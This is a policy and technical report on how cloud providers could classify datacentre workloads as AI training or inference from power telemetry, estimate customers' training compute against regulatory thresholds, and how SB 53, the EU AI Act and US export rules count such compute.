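A provider may prefer to measure the power of a whole building instead of every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated what a single meter would record. In the simulation, the training chips share a cycle that makes total power rise and fall about once a second, while inference has no such regular pattern.

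The beat drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson and colleagues divided five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second sections and measured the strength of each frequency in each section. Their program then searches for a sequence of strong frequencies, one per section, that changes little from one section to the next. If the best sequence is strong enough, the program classifies the readings as training.

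With the threshold set so that 1% of simulated data centres running mainly inference would cause a false alarm, the program detected between 96% and 100% of training runs, depending on how much the beat drifted. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

To show a beat that repeats about once a second, the meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Rahman and Tajdari took only one reading a second, so their forest must have relied mainly on slower changes and on differences in level.

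All of this evidence is simulated. The training half of the simulation rests on published measurements of real hardware, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a real service. The false-alarm rate depends entirely on what inference looks like, so the 1% figure is more an assumption about clouds than a finding. They also point out that some inference may follow a regular pattern, for example on servers that only do prefill or when a company runs a model over a large batch of documents. The program would probably classify such inference as training.

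### From test machines to a customer's cluster

The customers who matter most for compute thresholds rent thousands or tens of thousands of accelerators. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips, all in one machine, while Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used one chip.

Large training runs could well be easier to recognise than small ones. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the repeating cycle of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. In published measurements that they cite, power dropped by around 30% when many chips paused together to exchange data. A provider could also combine evidence from all the chips in a job. This would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't help with a program that the classifier always mislabels.

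Other changes with scale could make classification harder. Windows that contain only part of a training step could be common in a large run. Kimpson excluded such windows from his detection rates, and Gargiulo and Kulp had none, so neither study shows how a classifier would label them. Real jobs also last for weeks and include restarts, hardware failures and pauses, few of which occur in a three-minute test.

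The evidence is weaker for inference than for training. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test serving many users at once, data processing or business forecasting. Gargiulo and Kulp's data included no decode, and Kimpson's decode data came from one model far smaller than most commercial ones. Wang and colleagues' power recordings suggest that real serving is more diverse than any of these datasets. For a company that only serves a popular product, the false-positive rate is the figure that matters, but nobody seems to have published one for that kind of work.

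All the measured chips were also made by Nvidia. Google and Amazon rent out accelerators of their own design, which have different sensors and may behave differently, so they would have to build and test separate classifiers for these chips. Accuracy fell between consumer and data-centre GPUs even though Nvidia makes both, which suggests that Google and Amazon could not just reuse an existing classifier.

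The tests appear to include no rollouts, since reinforcement learning is not on Kimpson's list of workloads or on those of the two earlier studies. Better accuracy on these tests would not help a provider find rollouts on separate chips, because the correct answer in those tests is "inference" for any chip that only runs a model. A signature check would have the same difficulty, because if a customer declares that it is serving a model, chips that generate rollouts with that model might match the signature closely.

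A classifier has a better chance of separating generation from updates when the two alternate on the same chips. Windows of five to 30 seconds are short enough to tell them apart if each phase lasts for minutes, and the update phase should look like other training. But the phases may overlap, or one may end in the middle of a window, and these studies do not show how a classifier would label a window that contains both.

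Providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft are well placed to fill these gaps because they know which of the machines running their own models are doing pre-training, generating rollouts or answering users. They could record a few weeks of ordinary telemetry from those machines, hold out entire products and training projects for the test, and publish a separate error rate for each type of work, all without customers having to reveal anything.

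## Calculating a customer's training total

A classifier labels short windows of time, but a due diligence tier depends on how many operations a customer performs over months or a year. To get a training total, a provider adds up the operations in the windows labelled as training and then allows for the classifier's mistakes. At the published error rates, those mistakes would rarely move a customer into a different tier unless the classifier keeps mislabelling the same large job. The provider's decision about what to count matters much more than these mistakes.

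### From labelled windows to operations

The provider can apply the compute accounting formula to each window separately and add up the results for the windows labelled as training:

training total = sum of (chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Suppose the cluster in the earlier example, which serves users for 16 hours a day at 10% utilisation and trains for 8 hours at 30%, has 10,000 H100s. It performs about 8.9 × 10^19 operations in a 30-second window during training and 3.0 × 10^19 during serving. Each day has 960 training windows and 1,920 serving windows. Over a year, training comes to 3.1 × 10^25 operations and serving to 2.1 × 10^25.

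The provider needs the utilisation in each window, not just the average. Only a third of these windows are training, and if the provider simply took a third of the year's total, it would get 1.7 × 10^25 operations of training, little more than half the correct figure.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which dates from 1978. Applied to training, it starts from the two ways in which work can end up with a "training" label:

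measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The first term is real training that the classifier recognises, and the second is other work that it mislabels. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Rahman and Tajdari measured a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If 5% of a customer's operations are really training, the measured share is 0.989 × 0.05 + 0.0306 × 0.95 = 0.0785, or about 7.9%. The correction recovers the true figure:

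(0.0785 − 0.0306) ÷ (0.989 − 0.0306) = 0.05

A customer that performs 2 × 10^26 operations, all for serving, would appear to use about 6 × 10^24 of them for training. The measured training share would equal the false-positive rate, so the correction would reduce the training total to zero.

The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the error rates used. If this classifier's false-positive rate on a particular customer's work were 2% instead of 3.06%, a measured share of 7.9% would mean a true share of 6%. If the rate were 5%, the true share would be 3%.

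Edwards and colleagues' example shows how large this uncertainty can be. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's false-positive rate included only 32 uninfected people. Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate calls for the same caution because it is based on only 56 non-training workloads.

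The correction sometimes gives an impossible answer. With these error rates, it turns a measured share of 1% into about −2%. Edwards and colleagues treat such results as a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the case. A provider could record the customer's training as zero, but it should also conclude that the classifier performs differently on this customer's work than it did in tests.

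Recall and the false-positive rate also depend on the probability threshold for a "training" label, so the provider must use the rates for its chosen threshold. Rahman and Tajdari expect a provider to set a higher threshold than a regulator looking for hidden training would.

Researchers measure error rates as a share of windows, while the provider is counting operations. Suppose that a classifier mislabels 3.06% of a customer's serving windows, all of them prefill at 40% utilisation, and that the other windows run at 10%. The mislabelled windows would contain about 11% of the operations. A customer serving 2 × 10^26 operations would then appear to have used 2.2 × 10^25 operations for training, nearly four times the earlier figure. The provider could avoid this by weighting each test window by its operations when it measures the error rates.

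### Random errors and repeated errors

Random errors largely average out over a year, because a single chip produces about 1.05 million 30-second windows. If each non-training window had an independent 3.06% chance of a wrong label, the share mislabelled would almost always be within 0.04 percentage points of 3.06%. The customer that uses 2 × 10^26 operations for inference would then appear to use within 10^23 of 6.1 × 10^24 operations for training.

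Even without the correction, a customer would have to run about 3.3 × 10^27 operations of inference before false positives alone reached a threshold of 10^26. That would take around 700,000 H100s running for a year at 15% utilisation, more than all but the largest AI companies use. Missed training matters even less, because a recall of 98.9% would put a customer below the threshold by mistake only if its true training total was no more than about 1% above the threshold.

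These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in counting operations. Erben and colleagues estimated training compute for 23 models in two ways, one based on the hardware and the other on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

Errors do not average out if the classifier mislabels the same job every time. Suppose one product accounts for 60% of the operations of the customer that uses 2 × 10^26 operations for inference, and the classifier always labels that product as training. The customer would appear to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations for training, enough to cross the threshold. The correction would reduce this only to 1.19 × 10^26 because it assumes an average error rate, and the classifier is wrong about this product every time.

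A service that handles a steady stream of long prompts could be one such product, because its work is mostly prefill, which can resemble training.

Research on estimating shares from classifier labels suggests that a better formula would not solve this problem. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) tested several methods on data that differed from the examples used to build them. Many methods known to handle a change in the share of each class did not necessarily handle other changes, and none handled every change the researchers simulated. A provider's correction may therefore work well for a customer whose share of training differs from that in the test jobs, but fail for one whose serving differs from the serving in the test.

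Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for groups in which the test performs differently. A provider could treat each of a customer's products as a group, but it would first have to know which products the customer runs.

### Declaration, automated check and follow-up

Heim and colleagues set out how a provider could check customers' declarations in practice. The provider would begin with three preparatory steps:

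1. It lists the hardware arrangements it offers that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few types of chip and machine.
2. It collects labelled measurements from jobs that it runs or simulates on each arrangement. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data.
3. It uses the measurements to set thresholds for each type of job, or to build a classifier, and tests the result.

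The provider would then apply the process to any customer that uses or requests one of the listed arrangements. It would verify the customer's identity and ask the customer to declare what the hardware is for, what each sufficiently large job does, or both. An automated check would compare the declaration with the measurements, and staff would follow up where useful, especially when the classifier's confidence was low. Heim and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring for riskier work and say that occasional spot checks may be enough for less risky work.

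Follow-up is important because a wrong label could have serious consequences for a customer. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false positive leads to a report to a regulator. If a provider's system misclassified five of 100 large customers that only served models, the provider would report five innocent companies. With follow-up, it could first ask them for an explanation, as a bank does when it sees a suspicious transaction.

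In the example of the misread product, the customer would declare that it was serving users, but the classifier would label 60% of its operations as training. The provider could ask for evidence, such as records showing that the chips' activity rose and fell with the number of requests. If the evidence was convincing, the provider could add its measurements of the product to its labelled examples of serving. It would then have an error rate for that product and would not need to repeat the investigation every month.

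A customer whose training total exceeds the threshold could also declare that it trained several smaller models instead of one large one, which the total alone does not show. The provider could then check whether the timing and size of the jobs were consistent with that declaration.

### A rule with three labels

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a simpler way to sort jobs that needs no trained classifier. If the customer declares a job as training, the provider labels it "training". Otherwise, the provider compares three quantities with fixed thresholds: the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines. A job above all three thresholds is "training", a job above one or two is "potentially training", and a job below all three is "non-training".

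Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations when the law requires developers to report training runs of 10^26. They set it lower because several jobs may be parts of one larger run. Their threshold for operations per second would be low enough that a customer staying below it would need at least three to four years to train a frontier model. Training in three years a model that takes 10^26 operations requires about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. The bandwidth threshold would match the fastest links between accelerators.

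Large serving jobs can easily exceed at least one of these thresholds. A service running on 1,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would reach 10^24 operations in about five weeks, and the provider would then label it "potentially training" however slow its network was. A single job that spread 2 × 10^26 operations of serving evenly over a year would also perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second, nearly six times the threshold. Its label would then depend only on the network. If the machines had the fastest links, as they might for a very large model, the provider would label the service "training".

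Declaring the job as serving would not change this, because only a declaration of training affects the label. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they would rather carry out some unnecessary inspections than miss a training run, and they expect few companies to be large enough for the inspections to be costly overall. The rule could help a provider decide which jobs to examine, but it does not give a training total, because a job labelled "potentially training" could be all training or include none.

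### Five counting rules and four customers

Even if every label were correct, a provider would still have to decide which operations count towards the threshold. The four invented customers below show how much this choice matters. Each figure is for one year at one provider, in units of 10^26 operations, and the threshold is 1.0.

| Customer | Weight updates | Rollouts | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
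| A: runs a popular product on another company's model | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: trains a large model and has some users | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| C: relies heavily on reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| D: adapts a model and serves it | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

A provider could count all of a customer's compute, only weight updates, or all development compute, which for these customers means updates and rollouts. It could also count updates in full and all inference at a quarter. Finally, it could use a two-step rule, in which it reviews every customer whose total compute exceeds the threshold and then clears those whose development compute does not exceed it.

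| Counting rule | A | B | C | D | Customers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | A, B and C |
| Weight updates only | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | B |
| All development compute | 0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 | B and C |
| Inference at quarter weight | 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.68 | 0.2 | B |
| Two steps | Reviewed, then released | Reviewed and kept | Reviewed and kept | Not reviewed | B and C |

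B is above the threshold and D is below it under every rule. The result depends on the rule for A, which has a large total but does no development, and for C, which does a lot of development but relatively few weight updates.

Quarter weight lowers A's count to 0.5, but it also counts so little of C's rollouts that C falls below the threshold. No single weight would include C without also including A, because C reaches the threshold only if inference counts for at least 55% of its actual amount (0.4 + 1.1 × 0.55 ≈ 1.0), while A reaches it at 50%. To separate the two, the provider has to treat rollouts differently from serving.

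Ordinary labelling errors would not change any of these results. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates and no correction, a provider that counted only weight updates would get about 0.06 for A, 1.20 for B, 0.43 for C and 0.07 for D. D's figure is more than a third too high but still far below the threshold.

Some real systems spend a much smaller share of their compute on updates than C does. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to suggest ideas that help a second model solve problems. To score eight sets of suggestions for one problem, the system generates 1,024 answers and has a judge model assess each one. In a typical training step of 413 seconds, generating the answers took about 300 seconds, judging them about 85, and the update about 10. A provider that counted only updates would count about 2.4% of the step's time. The model that writes the answers never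 changes, so the provider could not identify this work as training by looking for regular transfers of new parameters to that model.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an even more extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so training updates were about 0.2% of the total.

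Erben and colleagues propose a definition of training compute that is broader than weight updates but narrower than all development compute. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games meet the second condition because their value for training depended on how well the model was playing at the time. C's rollouts would count for the same reason, bringing C's training total to 1.3. If C had instead spent the 0.9 on synthetic data that it could reuse to train other models, Erben and colleagues would exclude it, and the total would be 0.4. A provider using this definition would have to know what the inference produced and whether it could be reused.

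### What each rule requires the provider to know

The rules that separate C from A are also the ones that require information from the customer.

| Counting rule | Billing records | Telemetry | Information from the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | All customers | Not essential, but improves the estimate of utilisation | None |
| Weight updates only | All customers | Labels and utilisation for each window | None |
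| All development compute | All customers | Labels and utilisation for each window | What its inference was for |
| Inference at quarter weight | All customers | Labels and utilisation for each window | None |
| Two steps | All customers | Only for customers with totals above the threshold | Only for customers with totals above the threshold |

With quarter weight, the provider does not have to distinguish rollouts from serving, because both count the same. It needs only the customer's total and the part that went into updates:

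counted total = updates + (total − updates) ÷ 4

Counting all development compute is the most demanding rule because only the customer knows what its inference was for. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model adapted for fields such as law, describes how three open-weight models rewrote another model's answers. A judge model then discarded unsuitable versions, and the developers used the rest as training examples. A provider could tell that the rewriting and judging were inference, but not that they were producing training data.

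The two-step rule limits how many customers have to provide this information. D's total is below the threshold, so D cannot have done enough development to exceed it, and the provider need not collect telemetry on D. B's weight updates exceed the threshold on their own, so B would stay in the higher tier whatever its inference was for. The provider would have to ask only A and C how much of their inference (2.0 and 1.1, respectively) was for development.

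If C reported its rollouts, the provider could check whether the amount was plausible. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the usual estimates (2N operations per generated token and 6N per token trained on) to each round of reinforcement learning and adds up the results. Suppose C said that its model had 100 billion parameters, all of them used for every token, and that it had generated 450 trillion tokens and trained on 67 trillion. The provider could calculate the operations for each part:

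rollouts: 2 × 10^11 × 4.5 × 10^14 = 0.9 × 10^26

updates: 6 × 10^11 × 6.7 × 10^13 ≈ 0.4 × 10^26

These figures match the measured operations, so C's account would be plausible. A large mismatch would justify more questions, though the provider should allow for the typical 1.4-fold difference between estimates based on hardware and on parameters. The calculation cannot confirm what the tokens were for. The number of operations would be the same if C claimed to have generated all 450 trillion for users, but the provider would then attribute only 0.4 to updates and might release C along with A, unless network traffic or other evidence contradicted C's account.

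The first step of the two-step rule also depends on the utilisation the provider assumes. If D's total of 0.65 was calculated from billing records at an assumed utilisation of 34%, but D's chips actually ran at 60%, the true total would be about 1.15. D should then have had a review, although the review would probably have led to D's release.

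## What existing rules count

As of December 2026, no rule in force sorts cloud customers in general into due diligence tiers by their total compute. The laws that count operations do so for each model and place the duties on the model's developer, who knows what every job was for. Rules on access to rented chips depend mainly on who the customer is and where it is headquartered. A US rule from November 2026 comes closest to a compute tier, because it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies from China and certain other countries.

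| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Treatment of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded in January 2025 | Developers, and cloud providers with foreign customers | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Unclear |
| US proposal on foreign cloud customers | Apparently never final | US cloud providers | A foreign customer opens an account or trains a large model | Serving does not count |
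| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Counts if it is part of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Counts if it produces training data |
| US guidance of May 2025 | Guidance on existing rules | Chip exporters and others who support training | Knowledge that a model will serve certain military uses | Not a trigger |
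| US rule of January 2026 | In force | Chip exporters and their customers in China | An application to export certain chips | Covered, whatever the amount |
| US rule of November 2026 | In force | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | "Significant" compute for companies from certain countries | Appears to count |

The rules that count operations don't limit the count to a fixed period, such as a year. A model's count starts when its training starts and continues as long as the relevant work does.

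### Laws that count a model's training compute

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report to the government. Until the department wrote its own criteria, the order (Federal Register, 2023) applied this requirement to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The reporting section did not specify whether the computing power used to train a model included generating rollouts or synthetic data, so a developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning could have defended more than one total.

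President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. He issued a new order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's oversight of frontier models as voluntary and notes that it does not include formal licensing.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same 10^26 figure but is more specific about what counts. The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

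The natural reading of "computing for" reinforcement learning includes rollouts, since the model cannot learn without them, but the definition does not name them. Customer C in the earlier example used 0.4 × 10^26 operations for weight updates and 0.9 × 10^26 for rollouts. If all of this went into one model, C is above the California threshold when rollouts count and well below it otherwise. The definition does not mention synthetic data either, and the case for counting it is weaker because a developer can generate the data long before training starts and use it for several models.

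SB 53 also covers more than some researchers advised. A 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the known relationships between compute and performance concern that stage. But the law covers less than Casper and colleagues proposed. Their definition of development includes curating data, testing, and building the software that surrounds a model.

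A company that adapts someone else's model can produce a "frontier model" under the law without being a "frontier developer". Suppose a start-up uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The adapted model is a frontier model because its count includes the original run. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, so the start-up would not be one. The words "intend to use" also mean that a developer can have duties before its total reaches 10^26.

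The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning the company that puts the model on the market. It does not mean a cloud provider.)

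According to the Act's introduction, the total includes computation for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before its release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI build on this explanation. A forward pass that generates training data therefore counts, although it changes no parameters.

The same test should include rollouts, which a developer generates only to improve the model. It should exclude serving, and probably old user conversations that the developer later trains on, because the original answers were not generated to improve the new model. An evaluation that only measures a finished model would not count either. The Act's introduction makes no exception for reusable synthetic data, but the definition from Erben and colleagues excludes it.

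Under the guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model normally takes on a developer's duties for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The start-up in the California example used 0.5%, so it would not take on those duties.

All of these laws depend on information that developers have and cloud providers usually lack, such as which run produced which model and whether a batch of generated text was training data. A developer can still make mistakes or interpret the law in its own favour.

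### What the United States planned to ask of cloud providers

Executive Order 14110 also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The provider would have to name the customer and disclose that the training run existed.

This duty covered training runs above 10^26 operations. Until Commerce decided otherwise, the training also had to take place on a cluster in a single data centre, with fast network links and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Heim and Egan left out this second condition when they described the duty as covering all models above 10^26 operations. Reaching that peak would take about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about half as many at 8-bit. A foreign customer could have passed 10^26 operations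 in 90 days with 38,000 H100s, too few to meet the cluster condition, and its provider would not have had to report the run.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a draft rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft combined identity checks for foreign customers with reports on large training runs.

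The identity checks would follow the same basic procedure however much compute a customer used, although a provider could adjust its methods to the risk. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, even for a free trial, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, payment details and contact information, along with the names of anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it. It would verify these identities and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The checks would not apply once the provider had established that a customer and its owners were American.

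The draft addressed compute only in the reports on training. It defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This excludes serving users but includes reinforcement learning, where a whole cycle of rollouts and updates could reasonably count as one process. Whether generating synthetic data counts is less clear, because the model that generates the data is not the one that learns from it.

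Commerce would have published the technical conditions for a large model separately, and it suggested that they might include the compute used to *pre-train* the model. If it had adopted that condition, a provider would have had to report some foreign customers' reinforcement learning only because of the compute already used in pre-training.

A provider would have had to report a transaction when it had "knowledge" that the transaction resulted or could result in such training. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer if a provider deliberately ignored or avoided the facts. The draft illustrated this with several cases:

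- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model that meets the technical conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
- A US company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign customer. During training, changes in the procedure or new findings about the model's abilities give the company reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions after all.

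In each case, the provider learns about the training from an agreement, from knowing the customer's plans, or from doing the work itself. These examples suggest that the words "could result" do not cover every very large rental. The draft did not require providers to classify workloads from telemetry. However, Commerce asked which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model, and a high compute total for a customer could have become one. A foreign company that rented enough accelerators to serve a popular product might then have had to show that it was not training.

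The draft also applied only to services on which customers can run software they choose. It presumably would not have covered a customer that only sent prompts to a ready-made model, even if the customer used the answers as training data.

Commerce appears never to have completed the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. Rescinding Executive Order 14110 removed the original instruction to require training reports. But the identity checks also rest on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still revive them.

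Even a completed rule would not have created the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, because it would have covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues suggested extending the rule to domestic customers whose compute use reached frontier levels. Egan and Heim also wanted Commerce to collect data every six months on providers' compute sales to each region, including sales to customers below the threshold. A sudden rise in small rentals by Chinese companies might mean a developer was splitting up a large run, or moving its minor jobs to the cloud to free its own chips for training.

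Heim and Egan suggested using a cryptographic technique called private set intersection for customers close to the threshold. Providers could find out which of these customers were also heavy users elsewhere without showing each other the rest of their customer lists. They could then consider a customer's use at other companies, which none of the US texts on cloud customers requires.

### Export controls on rented chips

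Since 2023, the US government has addressed cloud access to restricted chips mostly by regulating the chips themselves, which affects cloud companies as buyers.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on chips used to train AI models. An exporter might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew that the company would use them to train a model for a customer from China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance set no minimum number of operations. The bureau's accompanying announcement warned about using American chips for training and inference of Chinese models, but the guidance concerned training.

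The bureau announced on the same day that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide chip controls in the last days of the Biden administration. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the rule was partly meant to restrict China's access to computing power through data centres in other countries. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that the bureau had to submit to Congress. Pillsbury, another law firm, took this to mean that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect then, though a later rule may have changed this. Commerce also drafted a rule requiring permits to export AI chips anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

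A rule that took effect in January 2026 mentions inference. It lets officials consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. The buyer must have strict know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places, and the application must state that the facility will manage and limit its cloud services, "including AI model training and inference". The published explanation of the rule sets no usage threshold for exempting a remote customer or for making the checks stricter. A facility therefore does not need to separate training from inference to know whether the condition applies.

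The November 2026 rule takes the amount of compute into account. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it aims to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which the agency can still revise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

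The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres in other countries. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, describes the remote-access controls as applying to certain activities of foreign data centres.

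How closely this resembles a compute tier depends on how officials measure "significant". If they measure each customer's operations or accelerator-hours over a year, the rule amounts to a single threshold for customers from the listed places. If they measure the share of a data centre's capacity that goes to such customers, the same amount of compute could make a company significant in a small facility but not in a large one. Either way, the threshold determines whether the chips need a licence, not how thoroughly a provider must investigate each customer. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to compute in general, so a Chinese company that used a data centre in Malaysia only for inference would seem to count as much as one that trained a model there.

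Members of Congress have also proposed laws on remote access. The Cloud Security Act, introduced by two members in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would not require providers to calculate anything. The Remote Access Security Act, an earlier House bill, would go further by allowing Commerce to control remote use of a restricted chip much as it controls a shipment. That would give Commerce a legal basis for limiting cloud use, but the bill does not sort customers by compute.

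### One project, two counts

Suppose a company rents about 32,000 H100s from one provider for a year to develop a single model and release an early version of it. The table gives the operations for each kind of work, in units of 10^26. The columns for the two laws assume that California's law counts rollouts but not synthetic data, and that neither law counts experiments on other models.

| Work | Operations performed | Developer's count under SB 53 | Developer's count under the EU AI Act | Provider's count of weight updates |
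|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rollouts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Synthetic data | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Training experiments on other models | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Evaluation | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serving | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The developer can truthfully tell California that its model took 0.80 × 10^26 operations, which is below the state's threshold. The same model is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The provider measured a total of 1.60 × 10^26 operations for the customer, twice the California figure, though neither company has made a mistake.

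The provider's count of weight updates, 0.90, is close to both legal counts only by coincidence. It leaves out the rollouts and synthetic data and includes experiments that belong to other models. If the company had run few experiments, the provider's figure would have been closer to 0.60.

The gap grows if the provider works only from billing records. Suppose that utilisation is 40% for pre-training and reinforcement-learning updates, 20% for experiments, and 10% for everything else. The rented chips could have performed 10 × 10^26 operations at their peak rate, so the real average is 16%. A provider that assumes 34% gets:

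10 × 10^26 × 0.34 = 3.4 × 10^26

This is more than four times what the developer reports under SB 53. If a regulator applied the 10^26 threshold from a law on models to customer totals, this company would be well above it, even though it has not trained a model of that size.

A provider's figure can also be too low. Suppose a developer spends 0.7 × 10^26 operations on pre-training in one year and 0.5 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning in the next. Its count under SB 53 is 1.2 × 10^26, because the law adds later reinforcement learning to the original training run. If the developer did little else, the provider's annual totals would be about 0.7 × 10^26 and 0.5 × 10^26, both below the 10^26 threshold.

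## Should due diligence tiers count inference?

Whether a due diligence tier should count inference depends on what the tier is for. If officials want to find the companies that build the most capable models, they should count the inference used in development and leave out serving. A provider cannot separate the two from its own data, so it should use a customer's total compute to decide whom to question, and the customer's answers to decide who faces stricter checks. Officials who mainly want to prevent misuse need a different trigger, because people can do serious harm with a model running on a handful of accelerators.

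### The case for leaving inference out

The argument for excluding inference is that tiers exist to find frontier developers, and running a model does not make any model more capable. On this view, counting inference would subject ordinary businesses to checks meant for developers and make the few relevant customers harder to find.

The premise about purpose fits Egan and Heim's original proposal, which was meant to help the government identify which companies to talk to about safety. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) similarly treats training compute as an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains that thresholds on training compute aim to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects. The same reasoning applies when a provider checks customers instead of models, because the government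 wants to know who could build such an object before anyone has built it.

Officials may also want to limit how much advanced computing certain companies can get for any use, which seems to be the aim of the US rule of November 2026 on data centres abroad. For that purpose, a year of inference matters as much as a year of training.

### Inference that makes models more capable

Serving a model does not on its own make it more capable, because answering users' questions leaves its parameters unchanged. But inference also includes rollouts, which are outputs generated for use in training, and these help make models more capable.

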